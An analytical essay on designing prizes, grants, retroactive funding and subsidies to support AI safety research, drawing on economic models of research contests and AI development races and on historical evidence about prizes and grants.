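A deadline tells teams how long they will have to wait, but the sponsor may set it too early for anyone to solve the problem, or so late that a finished result sits unused. An open-ended goal avoids both problems, but the sponsor may choose the wrong goal. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 10%. The American Economic Association's *Incentivizing innovation* (2020) recounts that somebody won, but Netflix decided that the gain didn't justify the engineering work needed to use the winning algorithm.

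*Designing Dynamic Research Contests* (Benkert and Letina, 2020) proposes a contest that the funder can stop in any period. Every contestant receives a fixed payment each period until the funder stops the contest and awards one final prize. In the paper's model, this leads to the same research that a fully informed planner would choose.

The teams work to win the final prize, while the interim payments give the funder a reason to end the contest once it has a good result. Without these payments, the teams would pay for any extra research, so the funder might keep the contest open in the hope of a slightly better result. *Designing Dynamic Research Tournaments* (Letina and Benkert, 2016) presents an earlier version of the model, which reaches the same outcome with a prize that rises over time, presumably because this also makes delay expensive for the funder.

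If the interim payments are too large, however, a team that has solved the problem may hide its success to keep collecting them. Suppose the final prize is 600, the team's cost of capital is 10% and the interim payment is 80 a year. A team with no serious rival that waits a year gets 80 now and a prize worth 545 in today's money, or 625 in total. If there is a 20% chance that a rival wins during that year, waiting is worth 516, and the team does better to claim the 600 at once.

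An interim *prize*, by contrast, goes only to a team that reaches an intermediate goal. Netflix also used one, for the first 1% of improvement. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study how such an award affects the teams that don't win it. Their model has two competitors and two stages, and nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible.

An award for the first stage shows that the stage can be done, which encourages a team that was about to give up, but that team also learns it is behind. When feasibility is seriously in doubt, the encouragement can matter more, and a prompt announcement helps. When everyone already knows the goal is achievable, the announcement may only discourage the team that is behind, so the funder may do better to wait. Halac and colleagues' case for secrecy did not include this encouragement, because in their main model a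 team either solved the whole problem or made no visible progress.

### Releasing a grant in stages

A milestone payment lets a funder learn about a project before paying for all of it. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* gives the example of a prototype, which provides information about a project's quality at a lower cost and lets the investor stop if the news is bad.

Suppose the running example's project begins with a pilot study that costs 20 of the 100, and the funder pays the other 80 only if the project passes. Half of all projects pass, including every one that would eventually succeed. The funder then spends an average of 60 instead of 100 and still gets a success one time in five, so its average gain rises from 100 to 140. But unfinished safety research may be especially easy to misjudge, and if the judges wrongly stop 30% of the projects that would have succeeded, the average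 gain falls to about 85, less than the 100 the funder would gain without a milestone.

Staged funding also gives a team a reason to delay. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) studies an investor who pays for a project round by round without knowing whether it can succeed. In each round, the team can do the research or divert the money to its own use. Success ends the funding, but a team that diverts the money leaves the question open and can ask for another round.

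In their model, a project is good with probability α. One round of funding costs cλ, and a good project succeeds in that round with probability λ, producing a payoff of R. It is worth continuing as long as αλR is at least cλ, so the efficient point to stop is when

α = c / R.

But the payoff has to cover two claims. The investor needs an expected cλ to recover the money, and the team needs an expected cλ as well, because it could take that much by diverting the funds. Funding therefore stops when

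α = 2c / R.

The running example shows how much this can matter. The shared idea has a 0.5 chance of working and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of success per attempt. An attempt costs 100, so c is 250, and R is again 1,000. The chance that the idea works falls to 0.375 after one failure, 0.265 after two and 0.178 after three. The efficient plan is to stop once this chance is below 0.25, which allows three attempts and gives a 39% chance of success. An investor who has to worry about diversion stops once it is below 0.5, so the team gets one attempt and a 20% chance of success.

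Bergemann and Hege also find that an investor who can't see what the team does may achieve more than one who can. If an investor sees that the team diverted the money, both know that the project is as promising as before, so the investor can't credibly threaten to refuse another round. The investor's only protection is to release the money more slowly. An investor who sees nothing assumes that the team tried and failed, becomes more pessimistic, and eventually stops funding the project. The team knows this, so it has less to gain from delay.

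This result depends on the project being able to continue forever. If the time limit is fixed and short enough, it is better to watch the team closely. A safety funder that knows its grantees well may find it hard to refuse them another extension, so a final date that it can't easily change would help.

Patience kept researchers honest in Maurer and Scotchmer's model of repeated grants, but here it makes a team harder to fund, because the team's funding ends when it succeeds. A funder could reduce this problem by promising a successful team support for its next project.

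### Retroactive funding and impact certificates

Retroactive funding postpones both the payment and the choice of criteria. The blockchain network Optimism runs the largest such programme among the cases here, rewarding projects for benefits they have already produced. By 2025 it had distributed over $100 million and earmarked $1.3 billion for future rounds, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman et al., 2025).

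Teams submit evidence of their contributions, and selected community members vote on the rewards. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) points out that the voting rules have to prevent collusion while letting voters express their preferences. Optimism tried different rules across its first four rounds. Voters have more evidence when they judge past work, but they may not use it well.

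Impact certificates add investors to retroactive funding. A certificate is a share in the credit for a charitable project. Investors pay for the work by buying certificates, and a retroactive funder later buys the certificates from them if it thinks the work did enough good. On Manifund, a website that hosts such projects, investors bid at different valuations and the highest bids take priority. Founders can keep some of the shares.

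The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a campaign for an animal welfare law. Two investors fund it, the law passes, and a charity buys their certificates for $75,000. Each receives $37,500, a 50% profit, which implies that they invested $50,000 in total. With a payment of that size, they break even on average only if the campaign had at least a two-in-three chance of success. As with any prize, the payment for a success also has to make up for the money lost on failures. If a funder only reimbursed the costs of successful projects, investors would soon stop funding them.

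In a 2023 test, the organisers promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects, and investors funded 18 of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that some projects collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others did far better than expected. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* says that investors in a 2024 round could use their winnings only for charity. Donors might accept this, but commercial investors would have no reason to take part. A contributor to *What happened to impact markets* suggests replacing certificates with ordinary company shares. Small funders would buy shares in a research company early on, and large funders would later pay the company prizes for good work.

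A harmful project costs these investors no more than a useless one. Suppose a project has a 0.2 chance of producing 1,000 of value and a 0.3 chance of doing 1,000 of damage. It does harm on average, but an investor who expects 500 for a success breaks even on it. Hypercerts' *Retrospective funding* advises against retrospective funding when a project might do serious harm, because an open market can't impose penalties afterwards. This limits its use for safety research that might also advance AI capabilities. Hypercerts also recommends ordinary grants or milestone payments when waiting would reveal nothing new.

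The Impact Markets founder suggests that retroactive funders could share the wait by forming a chain in which each buys from the one before. In the running example, where capital costs teams 30% a year and funders earn 10%, a buyer who pays the team after one year and then waits another two would reduce the cost of the prize from 873 to 625 in today's money. But that buyer would have to guess what the final judges will think. The same founder also suggests paying out when humanity has survived another year, or a year with human-level AI, but survival alone wouldn't show which team had helped.

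A comment on Delaney's post proposes a "Rolling Hindsight" prize, which avoids choosing a single date for the verdict. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, the first jury one year later and the last ten years later. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever it decided had done most to make things go well in that year. The 100 awards would cost $1 billion over 20 years.

Repeated judging protects good work that the early juries overlook, and a team that fooled one jury would still have to fool the next. But the later juries, which know the most, have less influence because their money arrives later. Each year's work can earn $100 million in total, which is worth only about $31 million to a team whose capital costs 30% a year. Almost 60% of that value comes from the first three juries, so the team would still have a strong reason to do work that looks good early.

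## When the teams doing safety research also race to build AI

The teams in the earlier models mostly had nothing at stake beyond the research itself. But many safety researchers work for companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems, and market leadership is worth far more to such a company than any safety award. The company can't use the same money or compute (chips and the time to run them) for both safety and getting ahead.

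*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, gives OpenAI as an example. In 2023 the company promised a new safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and less than a year later it disbanded the team. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) says the team had received only 1% to 2%. A funder who gives such a company a safety grant has to consider how the company will spend the rest of its budget and how its rivals will respond.

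### Splitting compute between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy compute and divide it between two uses. A developer that puts X_p into performance and X_s into safety gets

p = B X_p^β

s = A X_s^α p^(−θ).

The variable p is the performance of a developer's system, and s is the odds that the system avoids causing a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The term θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, the winner receives nothing and every developer loses d.

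When the developers are identical and all pay the same price, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is above α/β and raises it if θ is below. If every developer doubles both kinds of spending, the extra safety work multiplies s by 2^α, but the systems' greater capability divides it by 2^(θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the two effects cancel at θ = 1. The same doubling lowers odds of 9 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1 when θ is 1.5, and raises them to about 10.7 to 1 when θ is 0.5.

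A funder that pays part of every developer's computing bill could therefore make a disaster more likely. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for the systems that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, but a chatbot's harmlessness is weak evidence about catastrophic risks. The number of competitors may matter too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the effect of extra resources on risk changes sign once the number of firms passes a critical level.

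### Who can cause the disaster

A funder might instead subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is so large that nobody else can compete, the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety, and in the model the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. A modest subsidy may raise that chance, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. People seem to behave this way in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

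In this invented example, a subsidy makes the leader slightly safer and its rival more reckless. How much the rival's corner-cutting matters depends on whether a developer that loses the race can still cause a disaster.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning | 90% | 95% |
| Leader's chance of causing a disaster, if it can | 1% | 0.5% |
| Rival's chance of causing a disaster, if it can | 30% | 40% |
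| Overall risk if only the winner can cause one | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Overall risk if either developer can | 31% | 40% |

Jensen and colleagues compare subsidizing the more productive developer with giving the same subsidy to its competitor. If only the winner is dangerous, subsidizing the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which safety gets harder as performance rises. If every competitor is dangerous, subsidizing the more productive developer is better only when θ is high enough. In their illustration, giving no subsidy is better still when θ is very high.

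Other models also differ on this assumption. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, from Jensen's own series of posts, contrasts this approach with an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which only the most capable developer can cause a disaster and a developer that can't win stays out of the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), too, only the leader's technology level affects the risk. That assumption seems reasonable for dangers that only the most advanced system could pose, but less so for a model that helps someone make a weapon, since the second-best model might help almost as much.

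Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the developer that cares most about safety is reliably right only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is extremely easy. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because it will compromise on safety if it falls behind, whereas a worried developer won't compromise much.

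These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, and Jensen and colleagues don't claim to have proved them.

### Subsidies and penalties tied to a safety level

A follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, summarises an unpublished paper by Jensen and the same two colleagues that compares three other policies. The first is a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research. The second is a subsidy on all their spending, which they receive only if an auditor certifies that their plans will reach a required level of safety. The third is a penalty for failing such an audit. Roughly speaking, all three do better than unconditional compute subsidies, and the second and third can produce much more safety at lower cost than the first.

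An earmarked subsidy can fail to increase safety research, because a developer that already planned to spend 100 on safety can accept a safety grant of 100 and move its own money to performance. ARI tries to prevent this with a 25% tax credit for safety research that applies only to spending above the previous year's. But if the credit covers only the excess, a company that permanently raises its spending by 100 a year receives 25 once and nothing after that, because the higher figure becomes the baseline.

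A subsidy tied to a safety level leaves less room for this, because the developer still has to meet the standard after whatever other changes it makes. The subsidy also goes to any developer that qualifies, so the funder doesn't have to guess which one is careful or worry about how the others will react to being left out.

A penalty works by making racing less profitable than being careful. Suppose two labs each earn 50 if both are careful and 30 if both race, and that a lab that races against a careful rival earns 70 and leaves the rival with 10. Each lab gains 20 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 30 instead of 50. A penalty of just over 20, if it were sure to be imposed on any lab that raced, would make both careful, and neither would have to pay it. According to the follow-up, developers may therefore welcome even severe penalties if these also bind their competitors.

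An auditor has to measure safety, which is difficult. The table shows how the sharp and blunt tests from the discussion of verification errors apply to these two labs.

| | Perfect test | Sharp test | Blunt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for passing, or penalty for failing, that offsets the gain from racing | 20 | 24 | 50 |
| Average subsidy to each careful lab | 20 | 21 | 35 |
| Average penalty on each careful lab | 0 | 2 | 15 |

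With the blunt test, a careful lab that faces penalties ends up with 35 on average, barely more than the 30 it would earn in an open race, so it might reasonably refuse to support the scheme. The table also leaves out the possibility that labs tune their systems to the audit, which would make the test worse.

In the model, the auditor can work out the resulting level of safety from a developer's plans. A real auditor can check how much compute went to a project called "safety", but if the certificate covers only that, the subsidy is again earmarked. People can also dispute whether a project counts as safety work. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even if no one has worked on safety. He replies that labs already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense.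 He seems right about elaborate schemes, but a lab can easily relabel work it was going to do anyway.

The auditors need incentives as well. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators. If they earn money only when they catch unsafe behaviour, the market for regulation becomes unstable, presumably because regulators who deter it have nothing left to catch. Paying them unless they miss unsafe behaviour works better. But somebody then has to discover what they missed, which is hardest for the rare and delayed harms that a safety funder worries about.

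A charity can offer a conditional subsidy, but it can't fine a company that never agreed to take part. ARI (2026) proposes government penalties for developers that miss binding safety standards, with some audits done by verifiers the government assigns rather than ones the developer chooses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests rewarding developers that opt in to private certification with protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, rather than with cash. If a certifier wrongly passes an unsafe developer, the people harmed by its model would bear part of the losses.

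### How much a safety requirement can do in a race

These policies all act on safety spending, but none limits how fast developers advance AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that advances more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of danger.

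Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) from one more month of delay. A common rule that binds every lab would accept the delay as long as V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the racing lab's threshold is about 8.3%, against 0.25% for the common rule. Of that 8.3%, 0.5 points arise because a lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning.

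The racing labs finish in 18 months but would take 69 months under the common rule. Gan then imposes larger safety shares on every lab.

| Safety share of compute | Racing labs' share for capability research | Chance of catastrophe with racing | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs respond to safer conditions by racing harder, and at a 25% safety share they leave nothing for customers. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if the labs had kept their research share at 50%, so racing harder cancels about a quarter of that reduction. Most of the remaining risk comes from how fast the labs were already moving. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls only to 57%.

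These figures are illustrations from a calibrated model, and much of the calibration is based on other people's judgements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The model therefore can't be evidence that labs race that fast. The 69-month figure also depends on a rule that cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute, which is close to stopping it. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%.

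The results also depend on assuming that labs hold their research shares constant, that earnings from customers don't affect their choices, that available compute doubles every six months whatever they do, and that the danger ends when the period does. Safety research also has to be productive, because without any learning, labs wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

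In some cases no value of κ makes the labs choose the 50% research share:

- the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months
- the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%
- the risk under strict safety regulation, which Gan sets at 40% to work out how productive safety research is, is above about 49%
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable models in use, as opposed to training stronger ones.

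The labs can still race, and they race even harder when Gan shortens the period to 9 or 12 months and keeps κ at its original value.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give more reason for hope. In their model, two firms can adjust their speed as the race goes on, and if the risk of disaster is high enough, both hold back without an outside rule. At moderate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at low risk only racing is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

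### Prizes that developers can enter

By Gan's figures, a month's lead in an even three-way race raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. If winning were worth $100 billion (an invented figure), that month would be worth about $1.7 billion. A $10 million safety prize would then compensate a lab for a delay of just over four hours.

In the running example, a project costing 100 with a 0.2 chance of success needed a prize of 500. If the project also delayed a lab's next model by one hour, it would cost the lab about 2,400, and the prize would have to be about 12,000 for a result worth 1,000. A prize can still attract a lab's researchers if their work doesn't take staff or compute from the race, but it won't persuade the lab to slow down.

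Results that improve capability as well as safety have the opposite problem. Suppose a lab can choose between two projects with the usual cost and odds, and success in either would win the prize of 500. One result is useful only for safety, while the other would also earn the lab 400 commercially. On average, the first project breaks even and the second gains 80, so the lab chooses the second. If the commercial value were 500 or more, the lab would do the work without a prize, so the funder's money would buy no extra research.

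The second project might also not be worth funding. If its safety benefit is worth 1,000 but it speeds up the race enough to do 600 of damage, its expected value is 0.2 × (1,000 − 600) = 80, which is less than its cost. Judges who looked only at safety would still give it the prize. They could instead compare entries at equal levels of capability, so that a lab can't win just by having a stronger model. But they would still have to estimate how much a result would speed up the race.

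Even a pure safety result can lose value once developers adopt it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which a breakthrough makes each level of performance safer, and companies respond by building riskier systems to get ahead. This can cancel the whole benefit, unless companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can. Gan estimates a smaller loss, with racing labs offsetting 26% to 34% of the gain when safety research becomes more productive. A result worth 1,000 would then be worth about 700, and the project would still be worth funding. In the first model, only very large safety improvements are certain to help, which favours prizes for major advances over small refinements.

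A funder should also avoid rewards that make commercial leadership more valuable. Arbel suggests that governments give priority in purchasing to companies that lead on safety. This might work if every developer that met a safety standard qualified, but a large contract for a single winner could intensify the race. In Gan's model, when the leader's share of the industry's value rises from a half to three-quarters, racing labs raise their research share to 95% and the risk rises to 81%.

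Requiring publication would at least stop the winner from keeping its discovery as a private advantage. In Gan's model, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Publishing one result in an otherwise secret race wouldn't have this effect, and could speed up every lab and the foreign competitors that the model leaves out. ARI's tax credit requires publication but lets companies redact sensitive findings, and a prize could do the same if the judges saw the full result.

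## Experiments and historical data from other fields

The models predict how teams respond to prizes and grants, but real researchers may behave differently. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review written for the funder Open Philanthropy, found surprisingly little evidence, and only one study that tried to measure whether inducement prizes cause more innovation. Most of the other studies it describes address narrower questions, such as how many contestants to admit.

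### Pay and exploration in the laboratory

Paying for results makes people work harder at routine tasks. Windscreen installers in the United States became more productive when their company replaced fixed wages with piece rates, and so did tree planters in a Canadian experiment. Ederer and Manso (2013) cite both findings in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* but argue that such tasks are a poor guide to innovation, which also requires trying things that may not work.

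In one experiment, volunteers at Harvard Business School ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, a player chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, from over six million possible combinations, and then learned the profit. A letter from the stand's previous manager recommended a recipe that worked well in the business district. The best strategy was to sell in the school district, but the manager's recipe did badly there, so players who moved usually had some poor rounds first.

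One group received a fixed wage, and another received half its profits from all 20 rounds. A third received half its profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failures did not reduce its pay. Two more groups had the same contract as the third, except that the game would end after ten rounds if their profits were too low. One of these two groups would receive compensation if that happened.

| How the players were paid | Share who found the best location |
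|---|---|
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, but low profits end the game early, with compensation | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| The same as the first row, but low profits end the game early, without compensation | 45% |
| Half of profits from all rounds | 40% |

The fixed wage resembles a grant, and payment for the last ten rounds resembles a prize that judges award at the end of a project. Payment for every round is more like a series of small rewards for measurable progress. Players paid this way stayed close to the old recipe. In the first ten rounds, they chose a new location only half the time, compared with 80% in the group with the best results. The experiment is therefore evidence for rewarding late success and against rewarding each small improvement along the way.

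The fixed wage did better than the simplest model of hidden effort predicts. Players on a wage had no financial reason to look for a better location, yet most of them found one. But they were less careful. Only 55% kept full records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid for the last ten rounds. Laboratory volunteers also have little else to do for an hour, whereas a research team on a grant can work on another project.

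The earlier calculation, in which a pilot study raised the funder's average gain from 100 to 140, assumed that the team would do the same research whether or not the funder might stop the project. In the experiment, however, the threat of early termination changed how players searched, and the share who found the best location fell from 80% to 45%. Compensation for termination recovered more than half of that loss. A funder that uses milestones might therefore do better to judge a team by what it has learned than by whether its early results are good, and to promise some money for winding the project down.

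Among players who received half of all their profits, those who were more risk-averse were less likely to find the best strategy and earned less on average. The model of risk aversion concerned whether a team would enter a contest, but this experiment suggests that a cautious team may enter and then choose a safe project.

The three main groups had only 46 to 51 players each. A rough calculation from those numbers puts the advantage of late payment over the fixed wage between 2 and 38 percentage points. Its advantage over payment for every round is more certain, at 22 to 58 points. In a second experiment, about prospecting for gold, contracts that tolerate early failure again did better. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 players in Shanghai and 144 in the United States. The registry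 still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

The computer calculated every player's profit exactly, so the experiment did not test payment for results that judges may get wrong. The stakes were also small, as players earned $24 on average.

### One prize or several

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) ran a software contest with 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prize money. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, entries were more novel when one winner took the whole prize than when it was split among more people. Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) found the same in an online experiment and in data from 260 contests on an innovation platform.

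These results are consistent with Halac and colleagues' finding that a public winner-take-all contest is best when everyone knows the problem can be solved, as was probably the case in most of these contests. The results don't test their more surprising prediction, that a hidden contest with a shared prize does better when teams doubt that a solution exists. Novel entries also aren't necessarily valuable. Suzuki's model predicts that winner-take-all prizes lead teams to take too much risk, and an unusually risky entry may well look novel.

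Hofstetter and colleagues also found that people who had won nothing in a winner-take-all contest put less effort into the next contest, and their ideas were less innovative. Most of the models leave this out because they treat each contest separately. A foundation that plans to hold a safety contest every year should probably give several prizes, even if a single large one would produce better entries in the first year.

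A prize can also reward a group's total innovativeness instead of the best single idea. Brüggemann and Meub (2015) compared the two designs in a laboratory experiment and found that neither was clearly better.

People may also do better work under an arrangement they have chosen. Boudreau and Lakhani (2011) ran a ten-day contest for more than 500 software developers and found that letting them choose the setting they worked in could raise their effort and the quality of their solutions. This gives some support to Rietzke and Chen's idea of offering teams a menu of contracts, although in their model the menu helps by revealing ability, not because people like having a choice.

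### How many contestants

The theoretical advice to admit only two teams came from models in which each team works less when it has more rivals. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found the same effect in data from about 10,000 software competitions. But competitions with more contestants were also more likely to produce an exceptionally good solution, and they gave better results overall when the problem was highly uncertain.

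This pattern supports restricting entry when the method is known, as in Fu and Lu's model, and admitting many teams when it isn't, as in Letina and Schmutzler's. The data can't show how many teams a particular safety problem needs, because a software contest takes each entrant days or weeks, whereas a safety project may take years.

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific challenges on a platform with over 12,000 scientists. Solvers whose field was further from the problem were more likely to succeed. If this also holds for AI safety, it favors open prizes, because a grant committee would be unlikely to choose an outsider. But outsiders may have been more likely to enter if they already had a promising idea, which would make outsiders in general look better at solving these problems than they are.

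### Prizes and the amount of innovation

The one study of how inducement prizes affect innovation output concerns farm technology. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual competitions from 1839 to 1939 and awarded medals and money. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) used data on nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries, and concluded that the prizes led to more patents. In one version of their analysis, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents.

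Kudymowa and colleagues trust the direction of this effect but doubt that we can learn much about modern prizes from Victorian farm machinery. Patents may also rise more than invention does if a contest persuades inventors to patent ideas they already had. And a funder can check a machine that has to work in front of judges about as easily as the backdoor puzzle.

Sigurdson (2021) studied scientific collaboration after the 2005 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles held by the US defence research agency DARPA. The study used data on more than 1,600 people to compare participants with similar scientists who hadn't taken part. Over the next ten years, participants gained 31% more co-authors a year relative to the others, and they were more likely to write with people from other disciplines. This may have helped the field, but nobody has shown how much innovation it produced.

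The evidence for recognition prizes, which honour past work, is stronger. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined 405 scientific prizes that committees awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topic had 40% more publications, 33% more citations and 37% more newcomers than matched topics that had won nothing. Matching can't rule out that committees noticed promising topics before their promise showed in the publication data, but the sample covers nearly all the recognition prizes of the period.

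Recognition prizes are the closest historical equivalent to retroactive funding, since neither sets exact criteria in advance. Their main effect may be on what other people choose to work on next, which a safety funder might want. But Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) found that researchers working close to a prizewinner's subject received fewer citations afterwards, except in fields that had been neglected before. AI safety may have been neglected ten years ago, but it probably isn't now.

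Nicholas (2013) studied prizes in Japan in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which mostly offered recognition rather than cash. The prizes increased patenting only in less technologically developed areas, and the estimates were imprecise. Ma and Uzzi (2018) followed almost 11,000 winners of scientific prizes and found that the awards increasingly went to a small, closely connected elite. Retroactive funding could also become concentrated in a small group if its judges mostly reward people they know.

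### Medals, publicity and money

The models assume that teams compete for the cash, but in practice teams often spend far more than they could win. Kudymowa and colleagues collected these estimates of spending but did not check them.

| Prize | Entrants' spending relative to the cash on offer |
|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight | 10 times on one estimate, 40 times on another |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | 50 times |
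| Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge | 10 times |
| NASA Centennial Challenges | About 3 times, counting only what it takes to win |
| English agricultural prizes | About 3 times |

The two figures for the Ansari X Prize show how rough these estimates are. Studies also tend to cover famous prizes, which probably attracted more spending than most. The reviewers' best guess is that a typical large prize attracts spending of 2 to 10 times the prize money.

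If money were the only reward, entrants' total spending could not exceed the prize for long. Each team in the models enters only if it expects to win at least what it spends, so the teams together can't expect to spend more than the prize. The Ansari prize was $10 million, so if entrants spent $100 million, they must have expected at least $90 million in other benefits or overestimated their chances. Rietzke and Chen's model includes such a benefit as π, the team's own benefit from success.

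Kay (2011) studied what motivated entrants in the Google Lunar X Prize, using interviews, questionnaires and direct observation, with two earlier space prizes for comparison. Entrants cared less about the prize money than about prestige, visibility, the chance to develop the technology and the income it might later bring. The prize money still mattered because it helped publicize the contest. Several studies find that medals motivate people more than cash does, although others find that cash also has some effect.

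This enthusiasm may not carry over to safety research, because most scientific problems don't attract the television cameras and wealthy sponsors that spaceflight does. Publicity is also expensive. Jim English, who wrote a book about cultural prizes, estimated that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 or more a year to run, including administration and publicity. On those figures, the running example's table of grants and prizes would leave out most of the cost of a prize.

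Kay also found that raising money sometimes took effort that teams might otherwise have put into the technology. The calculations with interest rates did not include this drawback of paying late. Kay concluded that prizes may need seed funding alongside them, which is consistent with the models that combine a grant with a smaller prize.

### Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan thinks prize enthusiasts have misread history. She examined prize-giving institutions in Britain, France and the United States, and found that they never awarded most of the prizes they offered. Judges were inconsistent and rarely explained their decisions. In Europe, she argues, rewards depended more on who the inventor was than on what the invention could do. Most organisations that specialised in industrial prizes eventually lost faith in them.

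This is very different from the success rate in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, where sponsors had paid in full for 12 of the 15 contests that had ended. Khan's evidence is probably more representative of ordinary prizes, because she studied the records of whole institutions rather than a list of examples. Her institutions are much older, though, and a modern sponsor can write better rules.

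Khan also found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas took out patents, while people with what she calls "rubbish inventions" applied for prizes. Ding and Wolfstetter's model describes this problem, and Hyatt's celluloid illustrates it. It matters most where inventors have a market for their ideas. Khan accepts that prizes may work where markets fail. Markets fail for tropical medicines, and they also fail for research to prevent rare disasters.

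Her other objection is that prizes waste the losers' work. A sponsor may get the efforts of many teams while paying for only one success, but all of those teams use up society's resources. The running example had the same problem when a prize of 1,000 attracted too many teams. Kudymowa and colleagues reply that losing teams learn something and may sell what they have developed. They may be right about space companies, but a team that fails to solve an alignment problem will often have nothing to sell.

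Khan mainly compares prizes with patents. Some of her criticisms of prizes, such as favouritism among judges, could apply equally to grant committees. Petra Moser, another economic historian, disputes that patents were the main driver of innovation.

### Evidence on grants

Some research funders already give scientists more time and tolerate early failure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) asked whether this makes biomedical scientists more creative. Ederer and Manso cite the study as one of several that give some support to combining tolerance for early failure with rewards for long-term success. They caution that in all of these studies funders and companies didn't choose at random who got which arrangement, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the results.

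The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, gives selected scientists large sums with few conditions. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) found that after scientists were selected, the articles they had already published briefly gained slightly more citations than comparable ones. The money could not have improved those articles, so the extra citations reflect the prestige of being chosen. An award that works like a grant can therefore act partly as a recognition prize.

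The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges also combine features of grants and prizes. The foundation pays for selected proposals in advance, and in some programmes a team whose project shows promise can apply for more funding. This resembles Maurer and Scotchmer's model, in which researchers stay honest because they hope for another grant.

### A food prize that nobody won

In December 2020 the XPRIZE Foundation launched Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million contest to make substitutes for chicken breast and fish fillet. The main sponsor was ASPIRE, part of Abu Dhabi's government research council. The top three teams were to receive $7 million, $2 million and $1 million. Nobody received any of that $10 million, but the finalists say they had met the published criteria.

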